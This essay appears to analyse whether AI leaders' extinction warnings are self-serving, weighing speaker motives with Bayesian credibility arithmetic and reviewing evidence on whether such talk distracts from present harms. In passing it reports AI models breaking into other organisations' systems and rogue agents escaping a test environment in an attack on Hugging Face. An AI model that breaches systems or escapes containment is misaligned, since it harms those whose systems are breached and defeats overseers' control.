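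Now that Anthropic's shares trade, researchers could run a better test. They could check whether the shares rise relative to those of other AI companies on days when Anthropic's leaders warn of catastrophe without proposing any limits. If they usually do, investors are treating danger as a sign of power. Researchers could do the same for days when the leaders propose new rules. If Anthropic's shares rose and those of smaller competitors fell, that would support the theory that the rules protect the leading companies. The method works only if the warning is news to investors, and it measures a company's gains rather than its leaders' motives.

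Internal documents could give better evidence of motive. In 2023, TechCrunch obtained a presentation that Anthropic was using to raise money. In the parts that TechCrunch quoted, the company said that its models could automate large parts of the economy, and that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. These boasts about power concerned automation and market position, and didn't depend on AI being able to kill people.

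A marketing plan with extinction warnings timed to product launches would be strong evidence for the advertising theory. A lobbying memo with estimates of how much a proposed rule would cost smaller competitors would be strong evidence for regulatory capture. The charge would be much weaker if records showed that sales staff had begged Amodei to stop because he was frightening customers, and that he had refused.

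## Does a speaker's motive bear on whether the warning is true?

A speaker's motive has no effect on whether an argument is sound, but it does affect how far we should take the speaker's word. Suppose a memo showed that an AI company timed its extinction warnings to suit its product launches. The memo would prove a commercial motive, but AI could still be dangerous, just as a building can burn down even if the person who sold its fire alarm earned a commission. Yet most people would believe the company's next warning less, and they would be right to.

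### Causes and reasons

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim by its origin when the origin has no bearing on whether the claim is true. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because she learned from a study that she would otherwise lose the election. Her motive is poor, but her position may still be right. He then imagines that the same position costs her campaign contributions. We might admire her courage, but concluding that she must be right would be just as fallacious. Anyone who thinks that Coxon's resignation proves his forecast makes this mistake.

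In a 1941 essay, the novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis described a related habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and explaining how he came to be wrong, instead of refuting him. Lewis called it Bulverism after an invented founder, Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answered, "Oh you say that because you are a man," and Bulver realised that he need never refute anyone again. A reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes Lewis as saying that the Bulverist tries to show that "the other man has causes and not reasons" while he himself has reasons and not causes.

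Lewis thought we should show that someone is wrong before explaining why they made the error. If a man says he has a large bank balance, his friends can find out whether this is wishful thinking only by checking his sums. If the sums are wrong, they can then ask why he got them wrong. Seymour's article passes this test, because he gives reasons for rejecting Bostrom's argument as well as a theory about why people in AI find it attractive. LeCun's remark that Amodei must be either dishonest or convinced of his own superiority fails it, although LeCun has argued elsewhere that today's language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence.

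People who fear AI also question their opponents' motives. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) sort sceptics' arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved" and hope to reveal the sceptics' motivations. They attribute one group's lack of urgency to a lack of education. But they also try to answer each argument, and they decline to say whether any particular sceptic has a hidden agenda. They advise readers to look for such agendas on both sides.

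Lewis chose an easy case, since anyone who can add can check a bank balance. Nobody can calculate the risk that AI will cause extinction, and few people have the time or training to check even the parts of the calculation that experts can do, so most of us have to decide whom to believe.

### When we have to take someone's word

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other when she cannot judge the subject herself. He compares her to a juror who did not see the crime and has to choose between two eyewitnesses. The juror can still find out whether each witness was there and how good his eyesight is. In another of Goldman's examples, you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You have some reason to believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing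 a blindfold. The blindfold removes your reason for believing his descriptions, though they could still be true.

Experts' reputations are not enough to settle whether warnings about AI are true. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point out that Hinton and LeCun assess the danger so differently that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. Both men have won the Turing Award, so a novice can't use the award to decide which of them to trust.

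The September warnings mixed claims people can check with claims they have to take on trust. Anyone can read Bostrom's argument and look for a flaw. But outsiders have only Coxon's word that senior researchers are more frightened in private than they appear in the press, and the 10 percent figure is only Hubinger's judgement.

The 2023 statement on extinction relied on trust even more. It gave no argument, so readers could only reason that so many eminent people would probably not sign unless the danger were real. Klement calls this self-referential abduction, which means arguing that a belief is true because its truth best explains why people hold it. He shows that someone can fairly reply with a better explanation of the belief, such as wishful thinking or pressure to conform. If Calo is right that the signatories also had something to gain, their signatures are weaker evidence. Such a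 reply defeats the argument from the signatures but doesn't show that the danger is unreal, since there may be other arguments for it.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief given new evidence, can show how much a speaker's motive should matter. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) use it in *Argument Content and Argument Source* to explain why the same words deserve more belief from one speaker than from another. The difference lies in the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the speaker would make a claim if it were true, divided by the probability that the speaker would make it if it were false. Multiplying the initial odds that the claim is true by this ratio gives the updated odds.

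The numbers in this example are invented. Someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a certain danger is serious, and she then hears from one of three speakers.

| What she hears | Chance of hearing it if the danger is serious | Chance of hearing it if it is not | Her belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disinterested expert warns | 0.8 | 0.1 | 47% |
| A speaker who gains by warning warns | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% |
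| A critic who gains by calm reassures | 0.6 | 0.9 | 7% |

If there were a thousand dangers like this one, a hundred of them serious, the disinterested expert would give warnings for 80 of the serious ones and 90 of the others. Of his 170 warnings, 80 would be right, or 47 percent. The speaker who gains by warning would catch 90 of the serious dangers but also give 540 false alarms, so only 90 of his 630 warnings would be right, or 14 percent. The critic who gains by reassuring people would do so for 60 serious dangers and 810 others, so about 7 percent of his reassurances would be wrong.

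A speaker's motive makes a warning weaker evidence of danger, but it doesn't make the warning evidence of safety. Suppose a listener puts the risk at 10 percent. A warning from a speaker who gains by giving it should still raise her estimate a little, because he is more likely to warn when the danger is serious. If he were certain to warn in any case, she would learn nothing from his warning and should stay at 10 percent. Critics who call a warning marketing and conclude that the risk is close to zero are mistaken. They may be right to ignore the speaker, but then they should keep the estimate they had before he spoke.

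A warning would count as evidence of safety only if the speaker were more likely to give it when the danger was slight. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a liar, whose statements make the opposite more probable. Klement thinks such sources are rare. A teenager determined to believe the opposite of everything his parents believe might reliably give wrong answers, but wishful thinking and toys that answer questions at random are only unreliable.

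An AI company could be a source of this kind if it hid real dangers for fear of lawsuits and advertised imaginary ones to impress investors. Some critics come close to saying this. The record does not fit that claim well, because Anthropic disclosed a real and embarrassing danger when it admitted that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. But if critics could show that the companies usually keep quiet about dangers they have confirmed, they would have good reason to treat the companies' louder warnings as evidence against the dangers described.

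A speaker's motive is a reason to discount only the claims we take on trust. If Hubinger published a proof that a certain training method produces deceptive machines, other researchers could check it, and his shares in Anthropic would not affect whether it was correct. A motive would still be a reason to ask what he had left out, because readers can check published steps more easily than they can notice a missing experiment.

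Studies suggest that ordinary people reason somewhat like this. In two experiments, Hahn and colleagues found that the strength of an argument and the reliability of its source combined multiplicatively, as Bayes' theorem predicts. *Because Hitler did it!* (Harris, Hsu and Madsen, 2012) tested an especially crude argument from origin, that a policy must be bad because Hitler favoured it. Across three experiments, people found the argument more or less convincing depending on the probabilities that ought to matter. So people who hear that a speaker has something to gain need not treat it as a complete refutation. Newspaper columnists writing about AI often do, but they have an incentive to be more decisive than their readers.

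How much a warning should change a listener's belief depends largely on how strongly the motive affects what the speaker says. If the speaker who gains by warning raised false alarms about 30 percent of supposed dangers that were harmless, instead of 60 percent, his warning would raise the listener's belief to 25 percent. One way to estimate the motive's effect is to look at what someone said before he had anything to gain. By this test, listeners should discount Amodei's worry in 2013 less than the warnings he gives as a chief executive, though a person who says the same thing in 2013 and in 2026 is still only one source.

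### The critics' own interests

Huang sells chips, and as Axios noted, he can sell more if AI grows faster and governments restrict it less. So when he called the end of humanity "complete nonsense" in an interview for Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, his claim deserved the same skepticism as a warning from Amodei. He also suggested that some companies hope for regulations "to their advantage". He may well be right, but his own company would gain from having no new regulations. He sensibly advised policymakers to consult more than "one or two" chief executives, and that advice also applies when he visits the White House.

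Some of Huang's claims can be checked without trusting him. For example, a lawyer can test his claim that existing law is enough by looking at cases such as the attack on Hugging Face. But he offers nothing testable to support his estimate of a 0 percent chance that the world ends in 2030. Erik Gordon, the business professor who thinks Huang is a sincere optimist, told Axios that Huang would be more credible if he acknowledged people's fears and explained specifically why they should be less afraid.

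LeCun's interest is less obvious. His new company is developing an alternative to the language models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, so he gains if investors believe those models have reached a dead end. Dismissing the danger suits his business because models that have reached a dead end will not take over the world. But he dismissed the danger for years before he founded the company, and anyone who accepts Amodei's early statements as evidence of sincerity has to accept LeCun's too. LeCun's earlier statements were not wholly disinterested either, since he worked at Meta, which was also building AI and had its own reasons to keep the public calm.

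Critics of the industry have less money at stake, but they also have reputations to protect. Bender and Hanna published a book called *The AI Con* in 2025, and Marcus has written books and a popular newsletter about the failings of AI. If a language model did something widely seen as frightening, they would have to explain to their readers why they had called the technology overrated. Most people find that sort of mistake hard to admit, even when no money is involved. Yudkowsky and Soares face the same pressure, since having written a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would make it very hard for them to change their minds.

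Swoboda and colleagues point out that many people who signed the 2023 statement, including academics, politicians and members of civil society groups, do not share the executives' possible interests. They add that executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, typically played down the risks of their products. One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI and organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Readers can check the paper's arguments without trusting him, but his job is relevant when he and his co-authors say that a claim has no evidence behind it.

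The political philosopher Alexander Guerrero asks what a novice should do when all the experts may be biased. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero suspects that we are in this situation much of the time. In the invented example, a listener hears both the speaker who gains by warning and the critic who gains by calm. If neither influenced the other, the warning multiplies her odds by one and a half and the reassurance multiplies them by two thirds, so she ends up where she started, at 10 percent. She could likewise watch Amodei and Huang argue on television and have no reason to change her mind, unless one of them said something she could check.

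Such claims are useful for judging speakers as well. Hu and Ho, in *Common sense reasoning about credibility*, propose that people work out a source's expertise and intentions at the same time, and that they can do this rationally only if they already share some knowledge with the source. A listener who cannot judge forecasts about 2030 can check what the same people said about the next year or two, and whether they admitted their mistakes. Similarly, the Australian Parliamentary Library's *Expertise and public policy* recommends that policymakers ask about an expert's arguments, credibility, support among other experts and track record, as well as interests and biases. Much of the argument about AI doom has been only about the speakers' interests.

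### Warnings that cost the speaker something

People can make their claims more credible by making a sacrifice that an insincere person would not make. Such an act is called a costly signal. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in the 1970s to explain why employers value degrees. Even if a student learned nothing useful at university, her degree could show that she was able, as long as getting it was much harder for less able people. Biologists have used similar reasoning to explain the peacock's tail, which is too great a burden for an unhealthy bird.

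A sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity only if it would be harder for someone who is pretending. Giving up shares meets this condition well. A researcher who really expects humanity to die out by 2030 loses little by giving up shares that pay off in 2035, while a colleague who only pretends to expect it would lose a comfortable retirement. This is why Kokotajlo's willingness to risk about $2 million of equity is good evidence that he meant what he said. It would be weaker evidence if he had known that the sacrifice would make him famous, because a person who values fame more than money might do the same without believing the warning.

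In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested how audiences respond to people who speak against their own interests. They gave people statements by either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor about how much power the courts and prosecutors should have. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for less power, which would have benefited him. When he argued for more, he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor.

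Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken refined this in 1978 by separating two suspicions that listeners may have about a speaker. Listeners may think that his background has distorted his view of the facts, or that he knows the facts but is telling his audience what it wants to hear. Participants in the study read a speech by a politician who sided with the environment against a polluting company. The speech persuaded more people when they had expected him to favour business, either because of his background or because he was speaking to a pro-business audience.

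Kokotajlo's sacrifice is evidence only against the suspicion that he is deliberately distorting the truth. If he had spent years among people who exaggerate the danger, he could have risked all his money and still been wrong. In the invented example, a sacrifice can at most make a speaker as credible as the disinterested expert, whose warning raises belief to 47 percent. Even that expert gives some false alarms, because a sincere speaker can still be mistaken.

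Both studies measured how persuasive people were, not how often they were right. Still, the invented numbers suggest that the audiences responded reasonably. If the critic who gains by calm either warns or reassures, he must warn with probability 0.4 when the danger is serious and 0.1 when it is not. His warning would raise belief in serious danger from 10 to 31 percent, more than twice the level the same warning would produce if it came from someone who profits by it. If Huang announced that AI might kill everyone, people should take more notice than they do when Amodei says so.

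It is harder to say whether a warning from inside Anthropic goes against the speaker's interest. If Serazio is right, such warnings help sell the company, and Hubinger's statement served his employer. If they frighten customers and lead to strict laws, his statement was more like the criminal's call for tougher courts. The evidence that extinction warnings make money is weak, so readers should probably discount employees' warnings only a little. They should discount proposals more when these would help the speaker's own company, such as a licensing rule that it already meets.

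### How many witnesses are there?

People who believe in the danger often point to how many experts share their fear. Critics answer that many of these experts belong to one small network, so a hundred warnings may provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones.

Suppose each of the nine researchers on Zeteo's list gained by warning, as the speaker in the table does. With the invented numbers, their nine warnings together would raise belief from 10 to 81 percent if each had reached his view separately. If eight of them had only repeated what the ninth said, belief should rise to just 14 percent. The real figure must lie between these two, but nobody knows where.

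Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes two kinds of independence, deciding for oneself and having a different perspective. An expert decides for herself if she uses her own judgement and does not accept a claim merely because a colleague accepts it. She can do this even after hearing the colleague's reasons. But ten experts with identical knowledge and skills add little to one another even if they never speak, because they in effect check the same evidence ten times.

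Agreement within a close group is not always less reliable than agreement among independent people. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén offered a mathematical proof of something close to the opposite, but Wright identified a weak assumption in it. People who influence one another agree more often, whether they are right or wrong. Dellsén assumed that the close group and the independent group were equally likely to agree on a claim when it was true. All the extra agreement in the close group then had to be about false claims, which made that group look less reliable. If he had assumed instead that the groups were equally likely to agree on a false claim, the close group would have looked more reliable.

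Wright still prefers independent experts for a practical reason. People with different knowledge raise more objections, so they are less likely to agree on a mistake. Under his argument, critics of the AI safety network would have to show that its members do not hear serious objections or do not act on them, not just that they know one another.

An expert's agreement can add evidence even when she has already heard a colleague's opinion. *When experts disagree* (2006) criticises Goldman for relying on the principle that experts who are not independent add nothing, which it says is not true in general. A doctor who looks at a scan after a colleague has told her it shows a tumour is not independent of him, but her agreement is still evidence if she would have spoken up on seeing healthy tissue. A student who would have agreed with the colleague whatever he said adds no evidence.

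Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, and LeCun once worked in Hinton's research group. They have read much the same papers, yet LeCun rejects the warning that Hinton and Bengio give. Their common background evidently did not force them to agree, so the warnings from Hinton and Bengio together should count as stronger evidence than a warning from one of them alone, though weaker than warnings from two experts with no connection to each other.

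The same discount applies to the critics. Gebru and Bender co-wrote the paper that led to Gebru's departure from Google, Bender and Hanna wrote a book together, and Seymour took the word "criti-hype" from Vinsel, so the five critics do not provide five separate refutations. The staff who laughed at the warnings when the BBC called had also worked at a small number of companies, where one person's opinion can easily spread to everyone else.

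New testimony about AI risk adds the most when the speaker's background wouldn't predict it. A nuclear engineer who set out to refute the argument and ended up worried would add more than another worried graduate of the usual AI safety fellowships. So would a graduate of those fellowships who said the danger was small, since she would be risking her friendships and her next grant.

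## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

An honest and accurate warning can still harm public debate if it uses up attention that people need for something else. The distraction claim is that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms in this way. Scholars were making this claim before the alarm of 2023. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one humanities scholar said that books like Bostrom's tell wonderful stories, which makes the subject very easy to talk about but doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

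### The claim at its strongest

In the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender point to harms such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. They accuse corporate laboratories of using pseudoscience to steer regulators towards imaginary scenarios. They also criticise the promises that AI companies made to the White House in the summer of 2023 as toothless and aimed at theoretical dangers. But the companies also promised research on bias and privacy, which weakens this example.

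Timnit Gebru made a similar charge at the RightsCon conference that June. Swoboda and colleagues recount that she called the extinction story a diversion tactic by the same people who invest heavily in AI companies. According to *Big bang, low bar*, the editors of the journal Nature urged people that same month to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The subject had by then reached the White House and Downing Street.

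AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, gives the most detailed account of how the diversion might work. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with cigarette makers. In December 1953, tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives do something new by drawing attention to possible future harms so that present ones look small. They can then say that only the makers of such powerful systems know how to control them.

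Altman, Amodei and Musk called for a slowdown in September 2026, just as people of all parties were uniting against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms. Lennard finds the timing suspicious and argues that the talk is convenient for the executives, whatever they believe.

The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* argues that the more people discuss what AI might decide to do on its own, the less they discuss what its makers are choosing to do with it now. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, a reader could blame rogue agents and forget that OpenAI had built the test environment that failed to contain them.

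The argument that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms is a serious one. Legislators, editors and donors have limited time and money. Extinction sounds more important than any other danger, and it makes a better story than a faulty welfare algorithm. Rules about future machines cost companies little today, whereas rules about hiring software or data centres cost them money immediately. The companies therefore have a reason to encourage talk of extinction, and people who sincerely fear extinction help them without meaning to.

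If talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, we should expect people who hear it to care less about those harms, newspapers to cover them less, and lawmakers and donors to do less about them. Any of these predictions could fail while the others hold.

### What happened when people read about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the prediction about individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, each of whom took part only once. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

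Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, each with a few lines of text below it, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in tone or politics.

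Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up two things, so in the second they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. They asked all three questions in the third.

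The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment, and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows how ratings of immediate risks differed between people who saw the same headlines and the control group. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, a few results will look like real effects by chance, so the last column gives the p-value after they corrected for this.

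| Experiment | Rating of immediate risks | Scale | Change | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | capability | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Second | likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Second | impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Third | capability | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Third | capability | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Third | likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Third | impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

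Six of these seven changes are positive, although only the first is clearly larger than chance would explain. Most would be negative if reading about extinction made people forget about bias and job losses. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of such distraction.

The one negative result was for impact, the rating on which distraction seems most likely, because someone who has just read about the end of humanity may well feel that a biased hiring program is a small matter by comparison. The rating fell by 0.42 points, which only just missed the usual threshold for significance after correction. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this fall, and its result for impact is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. Averaging the two experiments gives a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance. The experiments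 are therefore strong evidence against a large distraction effect on individuals, but they can't exclude a slight one.

Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, even after reading the extinction headlines. Oddly, they rated the two kinds of risk about equally on impact. Taken literally, this means they thought a threat to humanity's existence would matter about as much as misinformation or lost jobs. Perhaps many people give a high rating to anything that sounds bad, in which case the impact scale is too crude to detect much.

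Reading a few headlines is also weaker exposure than people had in September 2026, when they heard about extinction for weeks from television, friends and politicians. The participants answered right after reading, and the results in the table cover only those answers, not what they later read, discussed or voted for. By 2024 the control group had also lived through a year of public warnings. If those warnings had already dulled concern about present harms, five more headlines might have made no difference. But people who had lived through that year still considered present harms the more likely danger.

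Hoes interprets the result cautiously, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published in September 2026, treats the experiments as evidence against the idea that such discussion simply distracts individuals, but leaves open its effect on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Nobody seems to have published a replication yet, so the evidence still depends on one team and on participants recruited through one website.

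Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for exposing exaggerated claims about AI, responded to the paper by publicly admitting that he had been wrong about distraction. He said he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He also thought the fear about policy had not come true, because campaigners against present harms and campaigners against catastrophe had often benefited from each other's work even while refusing to cooperate. His view carries some weight because the opposite view would be more convenient for a critic of AI hype.

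### What the news covers

Readers can only keep present harms in mind if somebody reports them. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) counted the harms reported in English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They collected 42,853 articles about AI and used a language model, GPT-4o, to pick out those that described an effect of AI on people. The model then summarised every negative effect, producing 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles.

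Societal risks appeared most often, in 50.6 percent of articles, followed by legal and rights-related risks in 32.9 percent. Existential risks appeared in 7.24 percent. The period covers all of the 2023 alarm, including both open letters and Hinton's departure from Google. If extinction took up so little of the coverage, it cannot have displaced much else, at least over the period as a whole.

Environmental risks, which include AI's use of energy and water, got the least coverage, at 1.86 percent. Existential risks got almost four times as much. A critic could fairly call that lopsided, but the count doesn't show that one topic displaced the other. Articles about data centres may have been rare because few people opposed the centres yet.

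Allaham and his colleagues could read only about a quarter of the articles they tried to collect, mostly because the rest were behind paywalls or had disappeared. Their method also gives a brief mention and a front-page story the same weight. It can't test Bender's complaint that journalists treat industry insiders as the only experts, because a newspaper can write about job losses often and still interview only chief executives.

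The same three researchers examined six countries more closely in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). The most common category of risk overall combined environmental damage with social and economic harms such as unemployment. In the United States, left-leaning outlets also covered this category more than any other, while right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious use of AI. An outlet's politics evidently affects which dangers its readers hear about, whether or not anyone is warning of extinction.

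Positive coverage of AI may draw more attention away from present harms than talk of extinction does. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues' review of 30 studies, most of which found growing coverage that was largely positive and treated AI as an economic story. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* reports that the tone of 1,466 Chilean news items moved from concern to optimism after ChatGPT appeared. Chilean journalists had spread their attention fairly evenly over eleven topics before ChatGPT, but afterwards two topics accounted for 77 percent of the items. Attention to AI can therefore concentrate on a few topics, as the critics say, but in Chile the cause seems to have been excitement about chatbots.

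Some newspapers were less cheerful about AI. *Less hype, more drama*, a University of Manchester study of the New York Times, the Dutch Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023, found more tension and uncertainty in their reporting than critics of hype had assumed.

None of these counts covers September 2026, when extinction must have taken up far more than 7 percent of AI coverage for several weeks. To find out whether that reduced coverage of other AI issues, researchers would have to compare the number of stories on topics such as data centres or facial recognition in the weeks before and after Coxon's posts. A fall wouldn't by itself show the lasting distraction that critics fear, because every big story displaces others for a while.

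### Laws and grants after 2023

In October 2023 Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, said that putting hypothetical harms above existing ones shifts "valuable resources and legislative attention". Soon afterwards, Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, looked for signs of such a shift. He says he is closer to the people who worry about catastrophe, which may have influenced what he chose to count.

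His main evidence is the executive order on AI that President Biden issued at the end of October 2023, after half a year of headlines about extinction. It dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as the dangers of the most advanced models. Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights, elections and labels for AI-made content. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but he wanted fewer restrictions on AI in general, so his decision is not evidence that talk of extinction had distracted anyone.

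Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 offers better support for the critics' view. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. Grunewald accepts this as some evidence that talk of extinction crowds out present harms, but he thinks it is weak because an international summit naturally concentrates on dangers that no country can handle alone, just as climate summits spend little time on litter.

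Grunewald then used a statistical model to estimate how Google searches about existential risk affected searches for other topics, after allowing for general interest in AI. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and interest in Bender by 0.4, while interest in copyright fell by 0.3. He mentions copyright as the one possible exception to his conclusion that present harms did not lose attention, but his results also show a fall of 0.1 for "AI ethics", with a margin of error that just excludes zero. In absolute terms, searches for both copyright and "AI ethics" were well above their earlier level. The model assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which Grunewald admits is false, so all these estimates are weak evidence.

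The Ford Foundation increased its funding for two groups that work on AI's present harms. It gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. Over the same period, its grants to Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. The MacArthur Foundation gave DAIR $1 million in 2021, and Grunewald lists no later grant from it. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

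These figures end a few months after the alarm began, and foundations often plan their grants a year or more ahead. The figures also can't show how much foundations would have given if nobody had mentioned extinction. Still, foundations kept funding work on present harms in 2023.

Much of the money for preventing catastrophe would probably never have gone to work on present harms. If Open Philanthropy lost interest in extinction, it would probably turn to other causes that effective altruists favour, such as malaria, rather than to audits of hiring software. Competition for people, which Grunewald did not look at, may be stronger. A computer science student can write only one doctoral thesis, and any student who picks alignment could have studied discrimination instead.

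Britain later provided a clearer sign of displacement. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. It thus set aside bias, a present harm, in favour of graver dangers, as the critics had predicted. But those dangers included fraud and child abuse images, which are also present harms. The Trump administration had also just made work on AI bias unpopular in Washington, which may explain the British decision better than fear of extinction does.

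A House of Lords committee had warned of this distraction a year earlier. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. The committee also said that nobody could rule out a catastrophe, so it had considered extinction without ignoring present harms.

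### Did the alarm weaken the EU's AI Act?

Kayser-Bril's chief example is the European Union's AI Act. He writes that in early 2023 politicians were discussing documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes, and that the Act, then under negotiation, threatened AI companies' profits. The two open letters came out after that. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement on extinction and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had accepted in the United States. He says that a few months later she pushed to water down much of the Act.

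The EU's AI Act is a good test because the Commission proposed it in April 2021, two years before the alarm about extinction, and the EU adopted it in 2024, a year after. If the alarm drew lawmakers' attention away from present harms, the final text should do less about those harms than the proposal did.

In several respects it does more. The 2021 proposal already covered AI that helps to decide who gets a job, a loan, a university place or a welfare benefit, and the final Act keeps duties for all of these. Lawmakers then added bans that the Commission had not proposed:

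- collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases;
- inferring people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from a profile of that person.

They also required public bodies, and some companies, to assess before using a high-risk system how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The European Parliament adopted its version, which included these bans, on 14 June 2023, two weeks after the statement on extinction.

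The Act's chapter on general-purpose models is the part closest to the extinction warnings. Developers of the most powerful models must test them for "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. National governments had begun drafting rules for general-purpose AI before either letter appeared, so the letters did not start this work, though they may have helped it progress. The chapter added to the rules on discrimination and surveillance rather than replacing them. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, even describe the Act as a law that deals with present harms rather than speculative future ones.

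Lawmakers did weaken some of the protections. Police may use live facial recognition in more situations than the Parliament wanted, and a company can avoid the high-risk duties if its system performs only a narrow task. However, governments defended the police exceptions on security grounds, not by citing extinction risk. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding rules for general-purpose models with self-regulation to protect European start-ups. Those binding rules were a response to fears about powerful AI, so the attempt to remove them is hard to reconcile with the idea that those fears served to weaken the law.

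OpenAI's lobbying for a lighter Act supports Kayser-Bril's view of its interests. But OpenAI was already lobbying in 2022, and it told officials that its product was not high-risk, which is hard to describe as using fear to distract them.

The strongest evidence that the Act was watered down comes from July 2026, when an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported. People wrongly refused a job or a loan by an algorithm will therefore wait longer for protection. But this was three years after the speech that Kayser-Bril cites, and supporters of the delay talked about costs for business and missing technical standards. The same amendment also addressed a present harm by banning AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent.

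Kayser-Bril is also too quick to say that officials never used to think about such things. He writes that US government documents from 2016 do not list the collapse of society among AI's risks, but at least one, the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, mentioned that humans might lose control of AI or even die out. It advised that such long-term concerns should have little effect on current policy.

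A weaker version of Kayser-Bril's argument could still be true, which is that lawmakers might have passed an even stricter Act if nobody had written the letters. Nobody can test this directly, but records of meetings between lobbyists and officials might help. If companies told officials to worry about superintelligence instead of hiring software, that would be good evidence that talk of extinction diverted attention. If they talked about costs and competition with China, as lobbyists usually do, the letters probably made little difference.

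### Do the two concerns compete?

Swoboda and colleagues have tried to turn the distraction claim into a formal argument and test each step. Their version starts with four things that talk of existential risk supposedly does:

- it increases hype and investment;
- it lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they argue for regulating themselves;
- it lets companies turn public discussion towards the future;
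- it leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

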